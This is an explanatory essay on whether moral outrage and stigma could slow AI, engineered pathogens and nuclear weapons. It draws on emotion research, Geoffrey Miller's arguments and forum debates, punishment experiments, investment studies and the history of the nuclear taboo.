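# Moral outrage as a way to slow dangerous technologies, and the risks of using it

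## What are moral outrage and moral stigma, and who wants to use them against dangerous technologies?

Moral outrage is anger at a perceived moral wrong, combined with a wish to see someone blamed, stopped or punished. People feel it toward a drunk driver, or toward a company that hid the fact that its product was poisonous. Some people who fear advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pathogens or nuclear war think that directing enough public anger at the makers of these technologies could slow development where technical argument and regulation have not. Critics answer that anger impairs judgment, divides the public and sometimes leads to violence.

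Anger passes, and an industry can wait it out. The advocates hope the anger will leave behind moral stigma, a lasting public mark of disgrace on an activity and often on the people who take part in it.

Suppose a university laboratory alters bird flu viruses to learn which mutations would let them spread between people. Residents of the town know about the work and have mild opinions on it. Some expect better vaccines, and others think the building is too close to a school. These are practical judgments, and a better air filter might change them. Then a newspaper reports that a technician caught one of the altered viruses and that the director kept it quiet for a month. Residents are furious and want the director dismissed, which is moral outrage. Over the following year, people stop asking whether the laboratory is safe enough and start asking how anyone could do such work at all. This shift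 from a preference or practical judgment to a matter of right and wrong is called moralization.

The laboratory carries a stigma if, ten years later, when the anger has faded, students still avoid the place and scientists who once worked there leave it off their résumés. A taboo is a stronger reaction, a prohibition so strict that even weighing the benefits of breaking it seems wrong. A virologist who asked at a conference whether the vaccines might justify the risk would disgrace herself. Backlash is broad, organized public opposition to a technology or its makers, including marches, lawsuits, boycotts and support for candidates who promise to shut the laboratory. Outrage often feeds a backlash, though people also join one to protect their jobs or the price of their houses.

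### Outrage, fear and disgust

A resident who is afraid of the laboratory and one who is outraged by it may both want it closed, but psychologists who study emotion and risk trace the difference between the two feelings to the beliefs that come with them. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* summarizes the theory that fear, which comes with uncertainty and a sense of having little control, makes people avoid risks, while anger, which comes with certainty and a sense of control, makes people more willing to take them.

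Lerner and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, tested the theory on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the September 11 attacks. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, and anger lowered both. The pattern appeared whether the researchers induced the emotion or the participants already felt it. Campaigners who use outrage to make the public take a danger seriously may therefore make it seem smaller. But terrorism has an obvious enemy, and anger at a well-meaning scientist may work differently.

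Fear is also less closely linked to moral judgment than anger is. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, people tended to judge an event as morally worse the more it disgusted, angered, saddened or scared them. The link with fear almost vanished once the researchers controlled for anger.

Psychologists disagree about whether disgust is part of moral outrage. Many studies measure outrage with questions about anger alone, and some researchers doubt that moral outrage is distinct from ordinary anger on one's own or someone else's behalf. Salerno and Peter-Hagene (2013), in *The Interactive Effect of Anger and Disgust in Moral Outrage and Judgments*, argued that outrage requires both anger and disgust. They gave 102 people an account of either a sexual assault or a church group picketing military funerals, and asked them to rate their anger, disgust and outrage.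 Anger predicted outrage only in people whose disgust reached 3.94 on a five-point scale, and disgust predicted outrage only in people whose anger reached 3.16.

In a second study, 118 students acted as jurors and saw evidence adapted from a real murder trial, including photographs of the victim's wounds. This time disgust predicted outrage at every level of anger, but anger still predicted outrage only when students also felt at least moderate disgust. Both emotions made the students more confident in a guilty verdict by increasing their outrage.

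These results are suggestive, but they rest on ratings that the same people gave in one sitting, and knife wounds would disgust almost anyone. The funeral picketing involved nothing physically repellent, so it is more comparable to a laboratory or a software company. For the picketing alone, the combined effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* also reports contrary evidence. Disgust lost much of its link with moral judgment when the researchers controlled for anger, but anger kept its link when they controlled for disgust. It seems safest to treat anger as the core of outrage and disgust as something that often accompanies it.

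Disgust matters here as well as anger because it seems to be directed more at a person's character than at what the person did. *Bad People Are Disgusting, Bad Actions Are Angering*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research in which Roger Giner-Sorolla and Hanah Chapman asked 87 American adults to compare two men who had each discovered that a girlfriend was unfaithful. One beat the girlfriend and the other beat her cat. Participants tended to judge beating the cat less wrong, but they thought worse of the character of the man who did it, and the worse they thought of his character, the more disgust they reported. Their anger did not rise in the same way. In two further studies, a character who wanted to hurt someone aroused more disgust than anger even when no harm followed, and a character who did harm by accident aroused more anger than disgust. The researchers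 called the findings complex, but the results suggest how outrage at something a laboratory did could differ from a lasting judgment on the kind of people who work there.

Anger and disgust also go with different ways of punishing. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) had 257 Dutch adults report the wrongs they encountered over two weeks, 1,507 in all. In the daily reports, people gossiped about the offender in 44 percent of cases, and confronted and avoided the offender in 35 percent each. Anger went with harsher punishment of every kind, whereas disgust went specifically with gossip and avoidance. People with less power than the offender confronted less and gossiped more.

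Most residents have little power over a university laboratory, and almost nobody outside the industry has any power over a large AI company. Stigma looks much like gossip and avoidance on the scale of a whole society. This comparison is an extrapolation, though, because the Dutch participants were reporting on people they encountered, and an industry is a different kind of offender.

### Stigma and regulation

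A regulator who wants to stop the flu laboratory needs a written rule that states what is forbidden and what the penalty is, and an office to enforce it. The director can appeal, and the legislature can repeal the rule. Stigma needs no rule or office, so it can affect work that no law forbids and laboratories in countries that the regulator's inspectors cannot enter. But no court hears appeals against stigma, nobody has the authority to end it, and it may harm the technician who caught the virus as much as the director who hid the infection.

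The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller gives the fullest account of what stigma might do to AI in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do most of the intellectual work that people do. Miller writes that the public comes to see a stigmatized career as evil and the people in it as tainted, which is worse than a loss of prestige. In his account, AI researchers would be about as reputable as convicted sex offenders, their parents would disown them, and landlords would refuse to rent to them. He expects that such a stigma could deprive AI of staff, money, suppliers and legal permission, and so delay it more than regulation alone would.

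Miller argues that stigma usually comes before law and makes it possible. Public horror at mustard gas in the First World War made it easier to ban chemical weapons internationally, and the stigma on human cloning in the 1990s did the same for bans on cloning. The reverse happened with cannabis in the United States, where the stigma faded from the 1960s onward and many states then legalized it. Miller adds that stigma also helps a law to work, because colleagues, friends and relatives who think an activity is evil will report it. He offers these cases as illustrations and does not test them. Each is also consistent with governments acting for reasons of their own, with public feeling mattering less.

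### Four points of restraint

The claim that stigma "stopped" a technology is vague unless it specifies the stage. A technology can be held back at four stages, or points of restraint: research and development, possession, deployment, and use. For the altered flu virus, research and development means making it, and possession means keeping samples in a freezer. Deployment would mean loading it into a weapon kept ready, and use would mean releasing it. With AI, a company develops a model by training it, possesses the finished model by holding it on its own computers, and deploys it by releasing it to customers, who use it for good or ill.

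Restraint in using a weapon does not ensure restraint in building it. For decades after 1945, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union used a nuclear weapon in war, yet together they built tens of thousands of them. Someone who cares only about use could call that a success, but someone who worries about accidents, theft or a leader who ignores the taboo would not.

The point at which stigma matters most depends on when the harm can begin. A nuclear warhead does most of its damage when someone fires it, so a stigma on use guards against the main danger. An altered virus can infect a technician during the research. Many of those who fear AGI believe that a capable enough system could escape human control soon after its makers build it, before anyone has chosen to use it for harm. If they are right, a stigma only on misuse would come too late. Miller therefore wants to stigmatize the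 research itself.

### The exchange between Miller and Johannes

People argued for and against outrage in April 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. A member named Johannes had published a post there called "Being at peace with Doom". He argued that a person can believe humanity is about to be destroyed, and even that nothing will prevent it, and still work calmly and hard against it. He thought panic did little for anyone's productivity.

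Miller replied that this calm might suit individual researchers, but that fury was useful too. As a parent he wanted to protect his children, and as a citizen he felt outrage at politicians who ignored the risk of human extinction. Anger also made him want to band together with other researchers instead of despairing alone. He argued that moral outrage tends to spark moral stigma, which might be a powerful way to slow dangerous technologies, including AI, bioweapons and nuclear weapons.

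In the same comment, Miller conceded that outrage tends to erode epistemic integrity, the habit of forming and stating beliefs according to the evidence, even when it hurts one's own side. He also conceded that outrage encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports what one already thinks, and reinforces tribalism, in which people judge claims by the group they come from instead of on their merits. It can also provoke violence. But he thought that in some contexts the gains in leadership and coordination might outweigh these harms.

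Johannes accepted that outrage could be useful, but thought the hard part was steering it. He proposed that anyone motivated by anger should test whether their reasons for it, stated plainly, would convince a neutral and curious listener. Miller answered that plain reasons often fail with the general public, because when someone says without any sign of anger that a technology may kill everyone, listeners conclude that the speaker does not believe it. He gave the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky. By Miller's account, Yudkowsky had warned about AI fairly dispassionately for over twenty years, and people told him that someone who took such arguments seriously would show more outrage.

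This did not persuade Johannes. He wrote that when he sees people argue angrily, he is biased against what they say and has to make an effort to take them seriously. He also worried that outrage would recruit people who were loud and furious about AI but did not understand the argument, and that they would defend it badly and make it easier for others to dismiss.

Miller granted that both concerns were valid. On the first, he thought the right amount of anger depended on the audience, since a tone that looks unhinged among careful reasoners can look sincere at a protest march. He conceded less on the second. Johannes wanted the public to receive the argument intact, but Miller was prepared to spread the conclusion without it. He guessed that about 98 percent of politics, activism and persuasion involves stirring up people who do not understand an issue deeply. He argued that most people will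 never understand machine learning well enough to judge the danger for themselves, and that there is no time to teach everyone. Those who do understand must therefore be willing to lead, using methods of persuasion they would not use on one another.

In another discussion on the forum, Miller argued that people who don't let themselves get angry about a collective threat are left with little but despair. Another member replied that knowing what is true should come first when it conflicts with motivation.

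Miller's essay on backlash, published on May 31, 2023, was more detached. He took no position on whether a backlash would be good or bad, and he rejected violence as almost always counterproductive. In the comments, he wrote that the challenge would be to apply just the right amount of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades but not so much that anyone got hurt. One reader replied that nobody could control stigma that precisely, and that fear of what an unstable person might do was no reason to soften the case against dangerous work. By September 2025 Miller had dropped this detachment, and at the National Conservatism conference, a gathering of the American nationalist right, he called on populists to wage a holy war against AI developers.

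By 2026, firms and politicians had to respond to anger at AI companies, and that year attackers violently targeted people or property connected with the industry. Anyone who tries to stir up more of this anger now has to consider that it may lead some people to violence.

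## How could outrage slow a technology down?

People who expect outrage to slow a technology have a chain of events in mind. In the bird flu laboratory, it starts with the technician's infection, a harm anyone can understand. Residents discover that their neighbors are as angry as they are, and some become willing to make sacrifices to act on it. The scientists lose standing, and old friends stop inviting them to dinner. Students apply elsewhere and donors choose other causes, leaving the laboratory with fewer people and less money. Eventually the legislature restricts the work, since hardly anyone will defend it.

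Outrage can fail to slow a technology at any step. Residents may be angry but do nothing, scientists may put up with losing friends because the pay is good, and the work may move abroad. Experiments give fairly good evidence that many people will pay to punish a stranger who has wronged someone else. There is weaker evidence that such punishment deprives an industry of what it needs.

### Miller's triggers and chokepoints

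Miller wrote his 2023 essay for a contest on the probability that someone would develop AGI by January 2043. He thought that many forecasters paid too much attention to technical difficulty and assumed that money and talent would keep growing. Public hatred of AI could cut off both. In his view, novels and films since *Frankenstein* had already taught people to fear artificial minds, so events that connected this fear to real products would be enough to produce that hatred. He called these events triggers and expected the main ones to involve unemployment, sex and violence.

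Miller expected lawyers, accountants, journalists and software engineers to lose their jobs to AI before manual workers did. Such people are politically active, they would have time to organize, and some would have savings to live on. Those with children would also be angry about their children's prospects. He also expected outrage over sexual uses of AI, such as fake pornography of real people and erotic chatbots with the voice of a neighbor or former lover. He thought journalists would cover these products in the most inflammatory way because outrage sells. His examples of violent uses included hackers crashing self-driving cars and terrorists attacking crowds with drones. The industry would disown each attack, but the public would notice that AI lets people kill from far away at little risk to themselves.

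One reader objected that, by the same reasoning about sex, governments should have banned the internet and video games long ago. Another pointed out that all these triggers involve misuse of fairly limited systems, while most of the danger comes from more capable ones. Angry voters might get a law against fake pornography without restricting AGI research.

Miller called staff, money, suppliers and legal permission chokepoints, because a technology cannot do without them and stigma could cut them off. He thought AI researchers would give way quickly because they are used to admiration and could earn a good living in cybersecurity or computer games. He contrasted them with behavior genetics and intelligence researchers, who have faced hostility for decades and have learned to live with it. But those fields still exist, which suggests that stigma drives out sensitive people and leaves those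 who are hard to shame. As another reader noted, those fields are also small and have little money behind them, which makes them much easier targets than AI.

Miller's argument about funding relied on the idea that moral disgust spreads by contact. Investors who found an AI laboratory repellent would also avoid the large corporation that owned it, and its share price would fall until it sold or closed the laboratory. The disgust would spread to suppliers in the same way, so chip makers, cloud computing firms, banks, lawyers, caterers and janitors might refuse AI companies as customers.

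He argued that prosecutors could charge AGI researchers under existing laws against reckless endangerment as well as under new statutes, and that police agencies would have a motive to pursue them because a new public enemy justifies a larger budget. He also thought that international limits on AGI were probably impossible without a worldwide stigma. He was less certain in his replies to readers, where he wrote that people's instincts for shunning those they consider evil are effective, but that it is an open question whether anyone can organize those instincts across billions of people.

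### Will people punish a wrong that did not hurt them?

Most people who would have to shun AI researchers have never met one. Stigma on that scale requires what economists call third-party punishment, in which people who were not harmed themselves give up something of their own to punish a wrongdoer.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people would spend their own money to punish unfairness toward someone else, in experiments with Swiss students published in 2004. In one, a player received 100 points, worth real money, and could give up to half of them to a second player who had none. A third player with 50 points could then spend some of them on fining the first. Each point the observer spent took three from the first player. The players were anonymous and played only once, so an observer who fined anyone lost money. Even so, about 60 percent of the 22 observers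 chose a fine for any gift below half. A player who gave nothing could expect to lose 42 points. Giving less was still slightly profitable, since every 10 points held back brought fines of about 8.4.

In another experiment, two players each decided whether to cooperate with the other, and again an observer could fine them. About 46 percent of observers fined a player who had betrayed a cooperative partner, but only 21 percent fined players who had betrayed each other. If the public judges companies the same way, it will punish a reckless AI developer less when the developer's rivals are just as reckless.

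Fehr and Fischbacher also compared bystanders with victims. Victims imposed much heavier fines, which made betrayal unprofitable, while a fine from a single bystander did not. They concluded that bystanders can enforce a rule if there are several of them. The difference gives some support to Miller's emphasis on triggers, because someone who has lost a job to AI has more reason to punish than someone who has read about the risk of extinction.

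It is less clear how far these results apply outside the laboratory. *Human and nonhuman norms* describes considerable disagreement over whether people punish at their own expense outside economic games and outside Western societies. In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich ran similar games in two Fijian villages and with students in Atlanta, and the villagers were substantially less willing to punish than the students.

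People may also overestimate their own readiness to act. Custom at Texas A&M University requires visitors to take off their hats in certain buildings. Asked about the custom, 62 percent of people said they would definitely or probably tell an offender to remove their hat. But when researchers followed people who kept their hats on, nobody said anything to most of them, and a keen minority did the enforcing. Stigma could still work, because declining an invitation is easier than confronting someone, and a keen minority may be enough if others follow its lead.

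### Why a stigma lasts, whether or not it does any good

Punishment benefits the public, but people are tempted to leave it to others. A resident who stays friends with the laboratory director still gets whatever safety the stigma brings, and she loses nothing. If everyone does the same, the stigma disappears.

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed mathematically how a group could escape this problem by punishing both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish them. The resident would then lose her other friends if she stayed friends with the director. This is close to Miller's idea that the taint on AI companies would pass to their banks and caterers.

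Suppose that following a rule makes a person worse off by *c*, and being punished for breaking it makes them worse off by *p*. Where nearly everyone punishes, people do better by following the rule whenever *p* is greater than *c*. This is true whether or not the rule benefits the group, which explains the words "or anything else" in the title of Boyd and Richerson's paper "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups". The same punishment could maintain a stigma on making nerve gas or on making vaccines, so the fact that a stigma has lasted is no evidence that its target deserves it.

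Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, doubted that people really punish those who fail to punish those who fail to punish, and so on without end. They proposed that a slight tendency to copy the majority would do instead. On their scale, zero means that people copy only whoever is most successful, and one means that they copy only whatever is most common. Without punishment, the tendency to conform must exceed 0.5 to keep people cooperating, and at that strength no new practice could ever spread. With one round of punishment already common, the necessary strength falls to roughly

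(chance of a mistake) × (cost of punishing) ÷ (cost of receiving punishment).

If people slip up 2 percent of the time, and punishing someone hurts the punisher a quarter as much as it hurts the person punished, the answer is 0.005. It is so small because people rarely have to punish anyone once almost everyone obeys, so being willing to punish is very little burden.

This result explains how a norm, an unwritten rule that people expect one another to follow, can survive once it is common, but not how a few angry people could start one. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles that addresses this problem. In the model, people punish only when enough others are ready to join in, and the burden on each punisher falls as their number grows. Public outrage could signal that others are ready.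 A resident who sees a thousand neighbors at a march knows that she will not be the only one to shun the director.

Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, showed that real people will enforce a harmful rule. They put players in groups of four with a common fund that returned only 0.8 units to the group for every unit a player paid in, so the group did best if nobody paid. Players who couldn't fine one another paid in an average of 0.7 units per round, compared with 3.4 for players who could. After the fines and the losses from the fund, the players who could fine one another finished 10.8 units poorer.

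The researchers then asked other people to judge the behavior. More than half called paying nothing very inappropriate, although it was the best thing for the group. Thirty of these people had seen the record of a group that could impose fines, and the more fines they saw, the more harshly they judged those who paid nothing. People may take punishment as a sign that an act is wrong, in which case a stigma could partly sustain itself. The players may have mistaken the fund for a useful one, but the public can make the same mistake about a technology.

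### How a norm spreads between countries

A stigma confined to one country may just send the work to another. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of how norms cross borders, a life cycle with three stages. In the first, campaigners called "norm entrepreneurs" persuade some governments, which adopt the norm for domestic reasons. Once enough governments have adopted it, the norm reaches a tipping point and a "norm cascade" begins, in which other governments give in to international pressure even if nobody at home is demanding the norm. In the third stage, which taboos have reached, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

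Finnemore and Sikkink thought that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. They also argued that some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The United States and China are plainly such states for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models and the firms that build them.

The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions established norms that spread quickly and became treaties, although the United States, Russia and China opposed them. Margarita Petrova, who studied both cases, argues that great power opposition can even help a new norm take off. But a country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer whatever Russia does, while a country with no frontier AI company changes very little by renouncing frontier AI, unless it controls something the companies need, such as the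 machines that make advanced chips. Countries can also abandon a norm they once accepted. In 2025 five NATO members that border Russia moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared invasion.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI researcher earns $600,000 a year more than she could in any other field. She would pay $800,000 a year to avoid being shunned by everyone she knows for working in AI, and proportionally less if only some of them would shun her. She would therefore pay $600,000 a year to avoid being shunned by 75 percent of them, so she leaves the field if more than 75 percent shun her.

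If half the people she knows shunned her, she would be unhappy but would stay. Her colleague would give up only $200,000 by leaving to design games, so he would go once more than 25 percent of the people he knows shunned him. A raise of $200,000 would keep the first researcher even if everyone shunned her, though her employer would then have less to spend on other things. It also matters who she knows. If most of her acquaintances work in AI, she would hardly notice even if three quarters of the country despised her profession.

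Now suppose the whole field has 100 units of effort, counting both people and equipment. Stigma reaches 60 of these units and cuts them to 30. The other 40 belong to people, firms or countries that the stigma does not reach. Their effort grows to 50 as they take on some of the stigmatized groups' staff and customers, a shift called displacement. Total effort falls to 80. If progress is proportional to effort, a project that would have taken ten years now takes 10 × 100 ÷ 80, or 12.5 years.

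| Invented case | Effort that stigma reaches | Other effort | Total | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stigma | 60 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Stigma, no displacement | 30 | 40 | 70 | 14.3 |
| Stigma, some displacement | 30 | 50 | 80 | 12.5 |
| Stigma, complete displacement | 30 | 70 | 100 | 10 |

The delay would be shorter if additional effort brings diminishing returns, as it does when researchers duplicate one another's work. If progress depends on the square root of effort, the project takes about 11.2 years instead of 12.5. A stigma that arrives halfway through a ten-year project also causes less delay, because it slows only the second half, which then takes 6.25 years instead of five.

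Displacement also changes who does the work. The share done by developers the stigma can't reach rises from 40 to 62.5 percent. If those developers are more careless or more secretive than the ones who cut back, the product arrives two and a half years later but may be more dangerous.

### Does stigma make money scarce?

Economists have studied funding more than Miller's other chokepoints, mostly through "sin stocks", the shares of companies that sell alcohol, tobacco or gambling. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that American pension funds and similar institutions held fewer of these shares than shares of comparable companies, and that fewer analysts followed them. Sin stocks also earned roughly 3 percentage points more a year, as one would expect if some investors avoided them and the rest bought at a discount. A higher return for shareholders means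 a higher cost of capital for the company, since it must offer more to anyone who funds it.

The extra return may have other causes. Hong and Kacperczyk themselves pointed to the risk of lawsuits, which social disapproval can increase. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi's *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017) found that the extra return disappeared after accounting for how profitable the companies were and how cautiously they invested.

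Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how much divestment, the sale of shares on moral grounds, should raise a company's cost of capital. They concluded that the effect is too small to change what companies actually build. When one investor sells on principle, another buys, and the buyer needs only a small discount if other shares would have given a similar mix of risk and return. In a simple model of this kind, the rise in the cost of capital is approximately

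*P* × *w* × *f* ÷ (1 − *f*) × (1 − *r*²),

where *P* is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares in general, *w* is the targeted companies' share of the stock market, *f* is the fraction of all wealth whose owners refuse to hold them, and *r* is the correlation between their returns and those of other companies. With invented but moderate values of 6 percent, 10 percent, 20 percent and 0.9, the cost of capital rises by about 0.03 percentage points. No board would cancel a laboratory over that.

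This is a serious problem for Miller's scenario, in which the share price collapses until the corporation gives up its AI unit. He considered investors who would buy the despised shares cheaply, and warned that they could lose heavily if the stigma never faded. But a buyer does not need the stigma to fade as long as the company keeps making profits. To deter such buyers, stigma would have to reduce those profits, by driving away customers or staff or prompting new laws. The calculation applies best to shares that anyone can trade. A young company that needs new money from a few large investors is more vulnerable, because there may be nobody to replace an investor who refuses.

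### Do angry people do more than share?

Petitions can be used to test an earlier step, from anger to action, because signing one takes only slightly more effort than sharing it. Stefan Leach and colleagues studied posts on X that linked to petitions on Change.org. Their paper's title gives the main result: *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media, But Not the Number of Signatures They Receive*.

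The researchers observed existing posts rather than assigning the wording, so the causes people post about angrily may also differ from the rest in other ways. A signature is also a poor measure of whether someone would shun a colleague or turn down a job. Still, campaigners who judge their success by how far an angry message travels are probably overestimating it. Wide sharing may nevertheless help if it shows people how many others are angry, which the quorum model requires.

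### Must nearly everyone share the stigma?

In an exchange about Miller's proposal, one critic argued that only a stigma as strong and universal as the one on incest would seriously hinder AI. He wrote that weaker stigmas do little where there is money to make, citing pornography. Many people look down on the industry, but it still attracts plenty of customers and skilled workers. Another participant added cybercrime, which takes more skill and carries more stigma than pornography but still flourishes in countries whose governments tolerate it.

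Miller answered that a hostile public could withhold almost nothing that pornography needs, since a few people with a camera and a room can make a film. An advanced AI system takes a lot of capital, skilled developers and computing power, and each of these depends on people who could refuse. He has also argued that a few million committed and influential people would be enough, since they would far outnumber those who work in the industry.

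Miller's argument is more convincing about large companies. In the worked example, the stigma delays the project even though it never affects 40 percent of the field, and the researcher's decision depends on the people around her, not the whole population. A stigma among computer scientists and a handful of chip suppliers might slow AI more than a much wider one among people who will never meet an AI researcher. But his argument depends on AI staying expensive. As computing gets cheaper every year, smaller and less visible groups can build a system of any given ability.

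Other readers doubted that a stigma on AI as a whole could form. One wrote that AI covers too many things, and that the public would blame the makers of killer drones or fake pornography while respectable companies joined in the condemnation. People who find AI useful at work or in medicine would also have reason to resist a general stigma. Miller thinks a public that saw AGI as evil would stop believing in its benefits, but this is easier to imagine for benefits that companies promise than for ones people already enjoy.

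Government programs are the hardest to slow with outrage. One critic predicted that states would sign rules against AI research and continue it in secret, and another expected at least one country to treat AGI as a matter of national security. A military program does not need private investors, and it can give its staff patriotic reasons to stay. It can also keep the work secret, so that neighbors don't know to shun the people doing it.

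## Has moral stigma restrained nuclear weapons?

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, though governments built about 125,000 warheads over the next seventy years. Moral stigma may explain part of this restraint, but political scientists disagree about how much, partly because it is hard to establish why something did not happen.

### Deterrence, tradition or taboo

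The usual explanation for nuclear restraint is deterrence, the fear that a nuclear attack would bring one in return. An article in War on the Rocks defends this view, arguing that American and Soviet leaders held back even in the Cuban Missile Crisis because the risks of a strike always outweighed the benefits.

Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, pointed out that countries have also held back when nobody could retaliate. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and an overwhelming advantage for years afterward. It lost in Vietnam without using the bomb, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Countries without the bomb have also attacked countries that had it, as Argentina did when it invaded the British-held Falkland Islands in 1982, apparently without expecting a nuclear response. Tannenwald argued that a taboo on the first use of nuclear weapons is a necessary part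 of the explanation, though not the whole of it.

T. V. Paul, in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (1995), studied how such attackers reasoned before they went to war. He later preferred the phrase "tradition of non-use" to "taboo". In his account, leaders hold back because breaking the tradition would ruin their country's reputation and encourage others to use the bomb. But they also weigh the benefits of using it, and in a bad enough war they might decide that those benefits outweigh the harm.

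The three explanations predict different things:

| | Deterrence | Tradition of non-use | Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would leaders use the bomb on an enemy that cannot retaliate? | Yes, if it is militarily useful | Only if the gain exceeds the damage to reputation and the danger of the precedent | No, even for a large gain |
| What do they talk about in private? | Retaliation and a wider war | Allies, reputation and precedent | Right and wrong, or they refuse to discuss it |
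| What if another country used the bomb and won? | Little changes while retaliation remains likely | Restraint weakens quickly | Most leaders still refuse |

Nobody has been able to observe the last case, so the argument depends on wars against weaker enemies and on what officials said in private. The private record is hard to interpret, because officials would never have discussed using the bomb if the taboo were perfect or if the bomb were useless.

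### What American officials said in private

The atomic bomb carried no special stigma in 1945. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. But when China entered the Korean War in late 1950 and threatened American forces with disaster, President Truman and his advisers considered using the bomb and privately ruled it out.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had military reasons not to use the atomic bomb in Korea. They wanted to save a small stockpile for Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. But a State Department official also warned that the world regarded the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", and that using it would seriously harm the United States even if ordinary bombs could have achieved the same military result.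 When Truman let slip at a press conference that the bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister rushed to Washington.

Some of the most revealing evidence comes from Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, who wanted to use the bomb. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand, so scarcity no longer prevented its use. Eisenhower told his advisers that it was "simply another weapon in our arsenal" and agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they would have to destroy the "tabu" on it. Dulles complained that the country was spending vast sums on weapons it could not use because of world opinion. They said this in secret meetings, so they were not invoking morality to impress the public. Even so, in May 1953 the National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if truce talks failed. China agreed to terms a few weeks later,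 and Tannenwald concedes that this was partly luck.

Eisenhower and Dulles openly weighed the benefits of the bomb, which people under a taboo in the strict sense do not do. They saw other people's revulsion as a drawback, much as Paul's theory predicts.

The Vietnam War provides better evidence of a true taboo. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, said he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, although official policy relied on the threat to do so. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, recalled that anyone in the Pentagon caught thinking seriously about using nuclear weapons would soon be in trouble. In 1965 he described to State Department planners a device that would use a nuclear explosion to drive metal projectiles, so that the target suffered only conventional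 damage. The planners still unanimously opposed it, and Cohen concluded that they objected to any nuclear explosion in war, whatever its effects.

The planners rejected the device without regard to its effects, which looks like a taboo, but a concern about precedent alone could also explain their decision. A rule against all nuclear explosions is simple and easy to check, and if it allowed mild ones, everyone would be tempted to claim an exception.

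The generals had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops besieged American marines at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington shut it down because they feared a leak to the press.

Nuclear weapons were also not obviously useful in Vietnam. In a secret 1967 study, physicists advising the Pentagon concluded that using them would bring little military advantage, and that American bases would be exposed if the other side obtained nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later said that fear of such retaliation had mattered very little in the decision not to use them.

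President Nixon seems to have had no moral objection to using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his staff drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He canceled it after huge antiwar demonstrations that October, and in his memoirs he suggested that the public furor had undermined it. The marchers wanted an end to the war and didn't know about the nuclear option, so if they prevented a nuclear strike, they did it by making any large escalation too unpopular.

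By the 1991 Gulf War, American officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons, even though Iraq had none and its troops were massed in open desert. President George H. W. Bush decided in advance not to use them even if Iraq used chemical weapons. The simplest explanation is that the United States could win without them. Tannenwald answers that the country had such good conventional weapons partly because stigma had led earlier governments to develop alternatives to nuclear ones. This is plausible, but it makes her theory hard to refute, because any practical reason for restraint could then count as a result of the taboo.

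### Fallout and the test ban

Tannenwald credits much of the taboo's growth to peace movements, which faced steady resistance from the American government. In a later article, she describes a rival account in which protest is unnecessary because the bomb is so destructive, and defense against it so hopeless, that an agreement not to use it is plainly rational. Two cases of public anger at a specific decision show more closely what protest can do.

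On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as expected. Radioactive ash fell on people in the Marshall Islands and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The boat's radio operator died that September. By the following summer, more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

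Americans had their own reason to be angry once scientists found strontium-90 in the milk their children drank. Strontium-90 is a radioactive substance in fallout that collects in bones. Researchers in St. Louis asked parents to send in baby teeth and found rising levels of it in children born during the years of heavy testing. In November 1961, tens of thousands of women demonstrated across the United States under the name Women Strike for Peace. The contamination was the kind of trigger Miller describes, a present harm to ordinary families that people could understand without a theory of nuclear strategy.

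But the protests did not bind either government. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within two months had tested the largest bomb in history. The United States resumed atmospheric tests the following spring.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and an agreement on nuclear testing followed. Their governments had disagreed for years about inspections, which the United States wanted because underground tests could be mistaken for earthquakes. They solved the problem by leaving underground tests out. Kennedy also hoped a treaty would make it harder for China and others to build the bomb. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

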